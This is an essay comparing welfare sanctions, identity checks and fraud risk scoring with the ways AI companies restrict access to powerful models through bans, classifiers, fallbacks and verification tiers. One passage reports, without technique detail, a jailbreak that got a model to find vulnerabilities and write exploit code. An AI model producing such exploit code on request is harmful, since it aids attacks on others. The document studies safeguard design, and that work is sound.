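# Lessons from welfare sanctions for behavior-conditioned access to powerful AI models

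## What benefit sanctions and restricted AI access have in common

Most countries that pay benefits to people out of work attach conditions to the money. Claimants have to look for jobs and attend appointments, and the authority can reduce their payments if they don't. Social policy researchers use the term conditionality for making a benefit or service depend on how the recipient behaves. A sanction is a cut, suspension or withdrawal of a benefit for breaking a condition.

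In 2026, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models run similar schemes. They close accounts for misuse, screen individual requests, and reserve some abilities for customers who have proved who they are and what they do. They do this because a model that can help a hospital find security holes in its network can also help someone else break in. Much work in computer security and biology is dual-use in this way, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

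Benefit sanctions and restricted AI access both make access to something valuable depend on conduct or proof of trustworthiness, so the welfare record suggests what problems to look for in AI access schemes. One is wrongful exclusion, in which an authority cuts off someone who met the conditions. Another is administrative burden, the time, knowledge, money and stress involved in completing forms, attending appointments and providing evidence. Some eligible people give up or never start, which lowers take-up, the share of eligible people who actually receive the benefit or use the service. Governments and researchers have been measuring these problems in benefit systems for years. AI access schemes have hardly any such record, and the main ones for security work took their present form only in August and October 2026.

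### The life of a Universal Credit sanction

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, in or out of work. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it in Great Britain. About 8.4 million people were claiming it in January 2026. According to *Benefit Sanctions Statistics* (Webster, 2026), only 2.04 million of them (24%) were in the groups that DWP can sanction, which it labels "searching for work", "planning for work" and "preparing for work". DWP asks nothing of most other claimants, for instance because they already earn enough or are too ill to work.

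A claimant who is looking for work accepts a claimant commitment, a written list of what they will do in return for the money, such as spending a certain number of hours on job search and regularly meeting a jobcentre adviser, called a work coach. If the claimant misses a meeting, the work coach can refer the case to a DWP decision maker, who imposes a sanction unless they find that the claimant had a good reason. For a single adult, the sanction normally removes the whole standard allowance, which is the basic personal amount, but any money for rent continues.

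The loss lasts for two consecutive periods. The first is open-ended and runs until the claimant complies, which in practice means until DWP accepts that they have done what they failed to do, for example by attending a rebooked interview. The second is fixed at seven days for a first failure and is longer for repeats within a year. DWP calls this a "low-level" sanction. Webster thinks the label is misleading because the open-ended period often makes the sanction longer than a medium-level one, which is fixed at 28 days.

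DWP does not publish durations by level, so the available evidence is small in scale. Caroline Selman's 2025 report for the Public Law Project and the Central England Law Centre, which Webster summarizes, used case records of 119 sanctions in Birmingham and Coventry. The open-ended period had a median of 26 days and ranged from 0 to 132. With the seven fixed days added, a claimant would lose about 33 days of allowance for a first missed interview, close to the median of 36 days that Selman found for the lower levels of sanction. The longest low-level sanction lasted about five months. The median loss for a single claimant over 25 was £524, against £283 for a court fine. People whose cases reach a law centre have probably fared worse than most, so these figures may overstate the ordinary sanction, and DWP data show a growing share of completed sanctions lasting four weeks or less. A sanction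 can also bar people from other support. Guidance for the Crisis and Resilience Fund, which English councils have used since April 2026 to help people with housing costs, rules out that help where a sanction caused the need.

Webster reports that DWP imposed 629,249 sanctions on 472,983 claimants in the year to the end of October 2025. Nearly a quarter of them (112,164) received more than one, and 30,921 received more than two. In the twelve months to January 2020, the last full year before the pandemic, DWP imposed 230,720 sanctions on 178,476 people, though Universal Credit was then still replacing older benefits and covered fewer claimants. In the latest quarter DWP sanctioned about 2.85% of the claimants it could sanction each month. The share serving a sanction at any one time averaged 5.86%, with 6.84% among people searching for work and little more than 1% in the other two groups.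 DWP measures this share on the second Thursday of the month (DWP, *Benefit Sanctions statistics to May 2025*, 2025).

DWP published *Benefit Sanctions statistics to May 2026* (2026) in August, and *Benefit Sanctions Statistics to August 2026* is due in November. The October 2025 totals are now a year old, but they describe a sanctions regime that had changed little under two governments, and ministers have shown no wish to loosen it. In December 2025 the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, included sanctions in a new employment package for young people, which he described as "opportunity matched by responsibility".

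Missing an interview or not taking part in one was the recorded reason for 90.1% of sanctions in October 2025. Webster doubts that this figure reflects what claimants actually did. The share was around 70% when Universal Credit began, then jumped from 72.7% in September 2018 to 94.8% in November, and claimants are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in two months. Webster suspects that staff changed the reasons they recorded. DWP had at some point introduced a new internal check on sanction decisions, which took up staff time, and a missed interview is easier to prove than, say, a half-hearted job search. This remains a hypothesis because DWP has never said exactly when jobcentres adopted the check. If it is right, the official reason for a penalty may just be the one that was easiest to document, and a company's records of why it closed accounts could become misleading in the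 same way.

### Four kinds of condition on AI access

The closest AI equivalent of a benefit sanction is the account ban, in which a user loses access after breaking a rule or seeming to. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News covered the case in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), and McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that it involved multiple accounts. A ban is the most severe restriction, and ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, a commentary on Anthropic's Usage Policy, lists throttling and suspension as well as permanent termination.

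Far more often, a company restricts a single request and leaves the account alone. It does this with a safety classifier, an automated system that flags requests or outputs that appear dangerous. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* sorted blocked requests into two categories. "Prohibited use" covered things with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware, and users could not unlock it by applying to Anthropic's verification program. "High-risk dual use" covered things like exploiting a vulnerability, which defenders also do to test their own systems.

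A gentler variant is the fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it or banning the user. Anthropic uses fallbacks for biology questions on Claude Fable 5, the first top-class model it released to the general public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses. The revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. By Anthropic's later judgment, most of the biology questions that the first classifier diverted could safely have gone to the better model. The company knowingly accepted this high error rate, and the affected users got weaker answers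 but did not lose their accounts.

Nationality can also be a condition of access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, *Fortune*). The ban applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic had no good way to separate users by nationality alone, so it switched both models off for everybody. The company complained that applying the same standard across the industry would in effect stop all new model releases (Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after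 US order limiting foreign access*). The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic then restored access for a set of US organizations (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

No customer could have met this condition by behaving well, so it differs from a sanction. The episode also shows that when a gatekeeper has to enforce a condition it cannot check person by person, it shuts out everyone, including people the rule was never aimed at.

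### What the verification tiers unlock

The last and most elaborate kind of condition is tiered access, which gives users different models, or different safeguards on the same model, according to what they have proved about themselves. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the public with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, and provides Mythos only to customers it has vetted through a verification program.

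| Program and tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for defensive security work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | The specialized model GPT-5.6 Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval, and fewer refusals on the newest general models, for authorized attack testing |
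| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, and development of exploits and offensive tools |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attack testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
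| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers | Mythos 5.2 and advanced biology capabilities |
| OpenAI Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers in dual-use areas of the life sciences |

In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced the Blue and Red tiers of Daybreak, its trusted-access program for cybersecurity. OpenAI normally screens cybersecurity requests with safeguards outside the model, and it also trains its models to refuse some requests. The Blue tier removes the outside screening, and the Red tier adds access to models trained to refuse less.

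OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%. Blue approval makes almost no difference for this sort of work. It helps with routine defensive jobs, such as reviewing code or taking malware apart, which the outside screening would otherwise interrupt.

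Individual researchers cannot reach the highest tiers of access. OpenAI does not let individuals apply for Red, and by November 2026 Blue no longer reduced refusals on the company's strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. By contrast, Anthropic lets independent bug hunters with Defense Access use Mythos 5.2, though not for developing exploits. Neither company treats payment as a qualification, and OpenAI says that a contract does not guarantee Daybreak access.

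Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 6, 2026, and now has three tiers. All three prohibit extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and approval does not loosen the safeguards on biology. The program also has a small penalty that resembles a benefit sanction. If an organization in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its permitted number of users, every workspace in that organization loses its special access until the number is back within the limit. The open-ended period of a Universal Credit sanction also lasts until compliance, but the organization can end its suspension at once by removing a user, whereas a claimant has to wait for an appointment and for DWP to accept that they have complied.

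The life-science programs are vaguer about what they unlock. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI promises vetted institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas and concedes that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Access to ordinary subscriptions can also depend on credentials. Under Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a laboratory can join the company's team plan for scientists only through a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution.

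People with no special status can still do a lot with the models. Anthropic says that its generally available models will review code, patch known flaws and triage security alerts without an application, and that applicants it turns down can keep using them. OpenAI allows threat modeling, secure code review and patching on its standard models. Anthropic's comparison of two models on a benchmark of scientific research tasks gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance outside the restricted fields. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. But an average over many sciences is a poor guide to the effect on a virologist, whose work may fall almost entirely inside the restricted area.

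### Five shared steps

A benefit system and an AI access scheme take a person through much the same sequence: identify, score, detect, penalize, review.

Identification comes first because an organization cannot keep a record of someone's behavior if it cannot recognize them. Universal Credit claimants prove who they are when they apply. AI companies have borrowed know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking, verifying who a customer is and what risk they pose before serving them. In scoring, the organization uses what it knows about a person to predict how likely they are to break the rules. It expresses this prediction as a number or category, called a trust score or risk score, and uses it to decide on scrutiny or access. Benefit authorities mostly use such scores to choose whom to investigate for fraud. OpenAI makes a similar but looser judgment when it weighs an applicant's identity,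 risk, intended use and likely contribution to cybersecurity.

A jobcentre can detect some breaches just by noticing that a claimant missed an appointment. An AI service relies on classifiers and stored conversations, which is why Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days. Two error rates are easy to confuse in detection. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people or requests that a system flags, and the false discovery rate is the share of flagged people or requests that are innocent. If 10 users in 100,000 are malicious and a system catches all of them while flagging 1% of the rest, its false positive rate is 1%, but about 99% of the people it flags are innocent.

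Penalties for AI users range from having a question diverted to being permanently banned, and benefit sanctions range from losing a week's allowance to losing several months' worth. In a review, the organization or someone independent of it reconsiders the decision. A sanctioned claimant can ask DWP to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, gives outsiders some idea of how often the original decisions were wrong. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects for its cyber program can reapply after seven days, but a new application is not a review of the first decision.

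The two systems apply these steps at different times. Universal Credit admits people because they are in need and enforces conduct rules afterward, while the AI tiers require proof before granting access and then continue monitoring. An honest person can therefore be excluded from an AI scheme without being accused of anything, and a count of penalties like DWP's would not include such exclusions.

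A benefit sanction takes subsistence income from someone who by definition has little else. A person shut out of an AI model loses a service and can often use another. A government department bound by public law imposes sanctions, while access to AI is usually controlled by a company applying its own terms. Sanctions are meant to make claimants look for work, and AI restrictions are meant to prevent attacks and weapons that would harm other people.

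## Checking identity and credentials

### How an honest person fails an identity check

In most online identity checks, the person photographs an identity document, such as a passport, and takes a selfie. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, tests whether the selfie shows a live person rather than a picture held up to the camera, and compares the two faces. Some services also look the person up in an official database. The service then accepts or rejects the person, and anyone rejected can usually try again.

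Honest people can fail any of these steps, starting with the document check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company uses an outside firm, Persona, and accepts only a physical, government-issued photo ID. It refuses digital driver's licenses, temporary paper IDs, student cards and employee badges, and an expired or damaged document can also fail. Someone who has lost a license and carries a paper permit until the new card arrives cannot pass with it, even though the government knows who they are.

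A person with an accepted document can still fail the check if their photo of it is blurry. The liveness test can mistake a real face for a fake in poor light, and the face match can fail if the ID photo is ten years old. A database check can fail because of a maiden name or a clerk's typing error. Face-matching software gives each pair of photos a similarity score, and the operator chooses the score needed to pass. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine people. Anthropic offers several attempts and then a contact form, and says that better light or a different ID resolves most failures. More attempts don't help someone who has no accepted document.

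*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) measured how often remote identity verification rejects genuine users. Working with the US General Services Administration, the researchers had 3,991 people each go through five commercial products on their own devices. The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine users, three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%.

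These rates are not the same as the share of people a real service would shut out. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't retake a bad photo, and a service that allows retries would shut out fewer people. But the figures also leave out everyone who abandoned the test midway, and those people were probably less comfortable with the technology. The researchers did not report how many impostors each product caught, so we can't tell from this study how much the rejections helped keep impostors out.

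### Which faces the software gets wrong

Face-matching software makes two kinds of error. In a false rejection it fails to recognize two photos of the same person, and in a false match it accepts photos of two different people as one. (Engineers call the first a false negative, the reverse of the usage in fraud detection.)

False rejections and false matches both affect some groups more than others. In a 2019 study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false rejection rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10% depending on the algorithm, and were often higher for women and younger people. With lower-quality images, they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. When the software compared one photo with another, false matches were more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. These findings appear in the U.S.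 Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* (2023), a warning to officials about face recognition in unemployment insurance. False matches harm people indirectly by making it easier for a thief who looks vaguely similar to claim benefits in their name.

False rejections and false matches also have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes much of the variation in false rejections to photographic problems, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera at the wrong height for someone very tall. False matches vary between groups even in excellent photos, possibly because the algorithm's training data contained too few faces from some groups. Better cameras and lighting can therefore reduce unequal rejections, but a service that asks people to photograph themselves at home has little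 control over either.

Fatima and colleagues tested the whole process, not just the algorithm, and found smaller differences than the NIST results might suggest. One product rejected Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones at rates above its margin of error. Another was unusually lenient toward Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Two showed no group differences beyond chance. But the margins were wide, from about 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points either way, and only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin. Three other products came close to the upper limit of the margin for that group, so a moderate disadvantage could easily have gone undetected.

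### Fingerprints for food rations in Jharkhand

The most careful evidence on how stricter identity checks affect honest claimants comes from India, where the public distribution system supplies subsidized grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. The state of Jharkhand decided to require cardholders to prove their identity at the shop with Aadhaar, a national ID number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) evaluated the change with a randomized experiment across 132 administrative blocks. The state introduced the fingerprint requirement first in 87 blocks, and the other 45 served as a comparison until they got it in May 2017.

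The main outcome was leakage, the gap between the grain that the government sent to dealers and the grain that households received. Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce it. Leakage in the comparison areas was about 20%, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake, so impersonation was not the main problem. Dealers often stole by giving real customers less than they were due, which fingerprint checks do not prevent.

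Cardholders had to put in more effort to collect their food. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the reform lost about 10% of the value of their benefits. They tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than other households. In 2017 the state cancelled cards that had no linked number, calling them fake. Its figures for the number of cancellations ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The economists' survey data showed that most of these cards belonged to real households, and nobody had told the cardholders about the cancellations.

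In July 2017 Jharkhand began a second reform, called reconciliation, which used the digital records from the fingerprint checks. The government subtracted from each dealer's next delivery whatever grain the dealer should still have had in stock. Many dealers no longer had that grain. In the first month an additional 1.6 million people in the blocks that had started early, 13% of all beneficiaries there, received nothing. Leakage fell, but about half of the reduction in supply came out of cardholders' rations. The state dropped the reform within four months and tried again in August 2018.

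Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. The economist Drèze and several co-authors dispute that summary in their reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. They argue that the experiment showed "pain without gain", as an earlier survey of 890 households by Drèze and others had. Leakage fell only during reconciliation, which the researchers studied with a before-and-after comparison rather than randomization, and the fall had largely faded after three months. Muralidharan and colleagues replied that reconciliation could have worked without hurting cardholders if the dealers' old stocks had been written off. That may be true, but it is an extrapolation, and the randomized evidence supports Drèze.

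Drèze also describes what happens to a widow whose worn fingerprints the scanner cannot read. Before reconciliation, the dealer might give her the rice anyway, since he lost nothing by it. Afterward, he would receive a smaller delivery if he did. The old system leaked grain, but it also let someone who knew her correct the scanner's mistake. Designers of a stricter system can easily overlook such informal corrections because no one records them.

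Jharkhand's first lesson for AI companies is that an identity check only stops people who pretend to be someone else. It doesn't stop a properly identified security professional from later misusing the model, just as fingerprint checks didn't prevent short rations. But it does create a record that lets a company connect the misuse to a person and keep them from opening another account. Similar records reduced leakage in Jharkhand, but using them hastily caused the worst of the damage.

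### Suspended unemployment claims in California

Identity fraud, which was mostly absent in Jharkhand, was widespread in US unemployment insurance during the pandemic. Criminals filed claims in other people's names, and four states paid out $9.9 billion on 1.1 million likely fraudulent claims in about six months of 2020. By 2023, 24 of the 53 state and territorial agencies had hired contractors that used face recognition, and 22 of those 24 told the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General that the contractors had reduced improper payments. This is the agencies' own assessment, but it is plausible because so many claimants were impostors.

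Around New Year 2021, California's Employment Development Department suspended 1.4 million claims from people who were already receiving money and required them to prove their identity or eligibility. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that, as of mid-February, about 409,000 of the 1.1 million people told to verify their identity had done so. Roughly 454,000 had never opened the message, 10,000 had started without finishing, and 71,000 had given up or failed.

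Many of those who didn't respond must have been criminals who would not submit a selfie. Others were unemployed people who missed a message, and EDD could not tell the two groups apart because neither replied. Of the people who completed the process, about 15% did not pass (71,000 of 480,000), though some of those were also impostors. KHSU's *Up to one million unemployment claims could face disqualification, EDD says* (2021) reported that waits at ID.me, the verification company, were so long that EDD extended the deadline from 10 to 30 days. ABC10 reported that the state's Legislative Analyst, a nonpartisan adviser to lawmakers, criticized EDD for suspending the accounts without warning. By then hundreds of thousands of people had gone a month or more without benefits.

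The consequences of a failed check matter as much as the failure rate. Some states let claimants apply on paper or visit an office, while others denied the claim and left the person to contest it. Oregon paused its automated checks to study who was completing them. It found differences between demographic groups and contacted claimants to find out more, but could not establish the cause. California has since simplified its routine checks and now uses ID.me when a claim needs additional scrutiny, according to California EDD's *Strengthening security and access with smarter identity verification*.

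### Know-your-customer rules and de-risking

Under the KYC duties in anti-money-laundering laws, a bank must establish who a customer is and, for a company, who ultimately owns it. The bank also asks what the account is for, checks names against government sanctions lists, and watches for unusual transactions. Customers who appear riskier get more questions and closer monitoring, which costs the bank more. A bank that misses a money launderer risks a very large fine.

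When vetting a type of customer costs more than the accounts bring in, a bank has a reason to close the whole group's accounts, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 the British bank Barclays told most of its money-transfer customers that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money home, needed a court order to keep its account open temporarily. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to de-risk, and that small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous countries were among the most affected. The scale of de-risking is harder to establish, partly because banks often give no reason when they close an account.

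De-risked customers have usually done nothing wrong, and better conduct would not get their accounts back. AI companies face a similar calculation. Vetting an independent researcher takes staff time and earns very little, and one serious misuse by an approved user could cost a company far more than the subscription was worth. There is little evidence yet that companies have dropped groups of users for this reason. But OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in some regions and says it cannot approve accounts in them under its current identity and eligibility requirements. A user there with an excellent record has no way to demonstrate it.

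### What AI companies ask for

Individuals face fairly light entry requirements. A bug hunter who wants Defense Access from Anthropic needs a photo ID, possibly a selfie, and a description of the work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI also asks for a government ID, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

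OpenAI then requires individuals with Daybreak access to have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device that stores the login credential. Identity verification connects an account to a real person, and the key makes that account much harder for a thief to take over. The requirement makes sense because a verified account with reduced safeguards is worth stealing. Biometric Update reported that existing members had to comply by September 1, 2026, but OpenAI's help page now gives the date as October 1.

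The rule creates new ways to fail. A credential saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify, and OpenAI names two models of security key that it currently rejects. Users need to turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security, which is unavailable on employer-managed accounts. Members of a company's ChatGPT Business workspace are still subject to the rule, so OpenAI tells anyone who receives the reminder and cannot enroll to contact support. People who lose a key can use a spare or a recovery code, which involves a 48-hour wait. Those who lose all their keys and recovery codes may permanently lose the account. A user whose security settings lapse has to verify their identity again and may not be approved.

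The higher tiers require evidence that a person belongs to the security profession. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and supply a client reference or redacted document from the past twelve months. An in-house team must show that its organization runs a proper security program and provide certifications, public work such as conference talks, or a redacted test report. Applicants must also attest to background checks and tight control over devices. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews within two weeks, but heavy demand has slowed them.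 It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government and has no target time for them.

These requirements are reasonable signs of competence, and the alternatives within each category help people who lack a particular document. But the requirements measure a person's position in an established industry more than their trustworthiness. A talented tester who works alone, has never harmed anyone and has no firm to support them can't get past Defense Access. A benefit office asks whether a claimant did what the rules required, but the accepted proofs here do not include years of good conduct on the platform.

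Users can also lose access after they have been approved. OpenAI discovered a technical problem in its verification process and, on correcting it, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. It apologized, called this "our error", and told those users to apply again. It reviews the new applications under its current requirements and does not promise to restore anyone's access. Support staff cannot override the result. As in California, the organization withdrew something it had already granted and left people to prove their case a second time. Losing Daybreak Blue is a much smaller loss than a month's income, since these users kept ChatGPT with standard safeguards, but they still had to do extra work because of the company's mistake.

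### The nationality order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed the order stemmed from a reported jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

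The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also said he had found no risk that other public models didn't already pose.

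CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* states that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic shut everyone out because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its existing identity check would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic had used it only in a few situations and it accepts driver's licenses, which in most places show where a person lives but not their citizenship. Many people also reach the models through an employer's software, where the AI company may never learn their names. Building a nationality check for hundreds of millions of users would have taken far longer than an evening.

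Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a selected group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to a small group of government-approved partners, about 20 customers it did not name. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide from July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

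For several days, organizations with government approval had the strongest models and everyone else waited, whatever they had done or could prove. Unlike California, which made individuals prove themselves one by one, Anthropic and the government resolved the episode by changing the model's safeguards. They added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Honest users regained access, but with more interruptions.

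Another order of this kind might end differently if companies could sort users by nationality. In *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. If a nationality check had been in place in June, US citizens would probably have kept Fable 5, but foreign researchers would still have lost it. With fewer people affected, there might have been less pressure to lift the order.

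### Approved, but not yet authorized

Passing a company's check does not always mean that a person can start work. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined ten programs that give academic researchers access to AI models or computing power, using their public terms as of September 19, 2026. Lavinda found few of the expected hidden conditions of entry. Nine of the ten programs stated who was eligible, and the ten together had only three implied institutional prerequisites.

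The gaps were in what the programs disclosed about access after the award. Six of the ten programs didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it. In eight or nine, the terms left it unclear whether a researcher could begin the intended use without further action by their institution. That last count is the least certain because it comes from two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents, which classified only five of the ten programs the same way on this point. It also includes programs where an obstacle was merely possible.

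Lavinda then followed one award, a 25-seat workspace under Anthropic's team plan for scientists at a US university. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda, the principal investigator, asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data, and received an automated ticket. Eighteen days later, the university had not made a decision, asked for documents or indicated who would decide. It still had not replied when the paper came out.

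This is one case at one university, reported by the person waiting, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But it shows how an access program can look successful from the outside, because Anthropic could count 25 seats as awarded while the lab's students were not yet allowed to use them. Lavinda calls this the "authorization gap" and suggests that programs publish the share of awards that reach first use and how long that takes.

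## Scoring people for risk or trust

### How past cases become a score

Once an organization knows who someone is, it can try to predict how they will behave. Most welfare risk scores are built the same way. The organization gathers past cases with known outcomes and labels each one, for example as "fraud" or "no fraud". It adds facts about the people involved, which engineers call features. A program then searches for combinations of features that tended to go with the "fraud" label and uses them to score new people. The organization chooses a cut-off and gives extra scrutiny to anyone who scores above it.

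Journalists were able to study this process closely in the Dutch city of Rotterdam, which gave them its model and code and accidentally disclosed the training data, the old cases from which the model had learned. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a system that scored the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021. It used 315 features, including age, gender, neighborhood, skill in Dutch, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model put each person through 500 decision trees. A tree is a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and the answers determine a value. Each tree was built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the combined values give a score between 0 and 1.

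Officials ranked everyone by score and sent about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list to investigators. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit.

Rotterdam could label only people it had already investigated, so its training data depended on whom it had chosen to investigate. It had selected some of them at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some through themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighborhood. Braun and colleagues explain that if tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations do, and more women than men come to the city's attention through tips, the model will learn to rate women as riskier, even if women and men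 commit fraud equally often.

About half the people in the training data were labeled as fraud cases, but the city found violations in only about 21% of a random sample of recipients it investigated. The training data included 52 people under 27, or 0.4%, though that age group made up about 7% of recipients. Age was still the most influential feature by a wide margin, and being young raised the score. The fraud label was also broad. Dutch law requires recipients to report changes in their household or finances, so a forgotten form and a hidden job could both count as violations.

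To see what the model had learned, the journalists made two copies of the training data that differed in only one feature and scored both. With everything else equal, people who struggled with Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off as people who spoke it well, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. When the journalists changed several features at once, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to score above the cut-off as single Dutch men.

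These tests show how the model treated people but not how often it was wrong about them, because the journalists did not have the fraud labels and could not check whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. If that refers to the share of checks that found a violation, about 32% of flagged people would have broken a rule, against 21% in the random sample. That improvement was small for a system that penalized people so heavily for their age and language. Rotterdam changed the features four times, could not remove the bias, and stopped using the model in 2021.

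### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

By then, a fraud hunt had already gone badly in the Netherlands. Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance, which the Tax Authority pays in advance and checks later. From 2013, the authority scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the risk classification model. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

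The model adjusted itself as new outcomes came in. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a loop in which the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often, with no meaningful human oversight. A civil servant reviewed each application with a high score but could not see why the score was high.

When the Tax Authority suspected parents, it often stopped their allowance at once and required them to send in documents. If anything was missing, such as a signature or proof that they had paid their own share of the fees, the authority could demand back the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also marked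 many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable repayment plan.

Some families were evicted because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage, and the strain broke up marriages. Heikkila reported in Politico on a mother named Leysner, who at first thought her tax bill was a big mistake. During the nine-year case, she suffered from depression and separated from her children's father.

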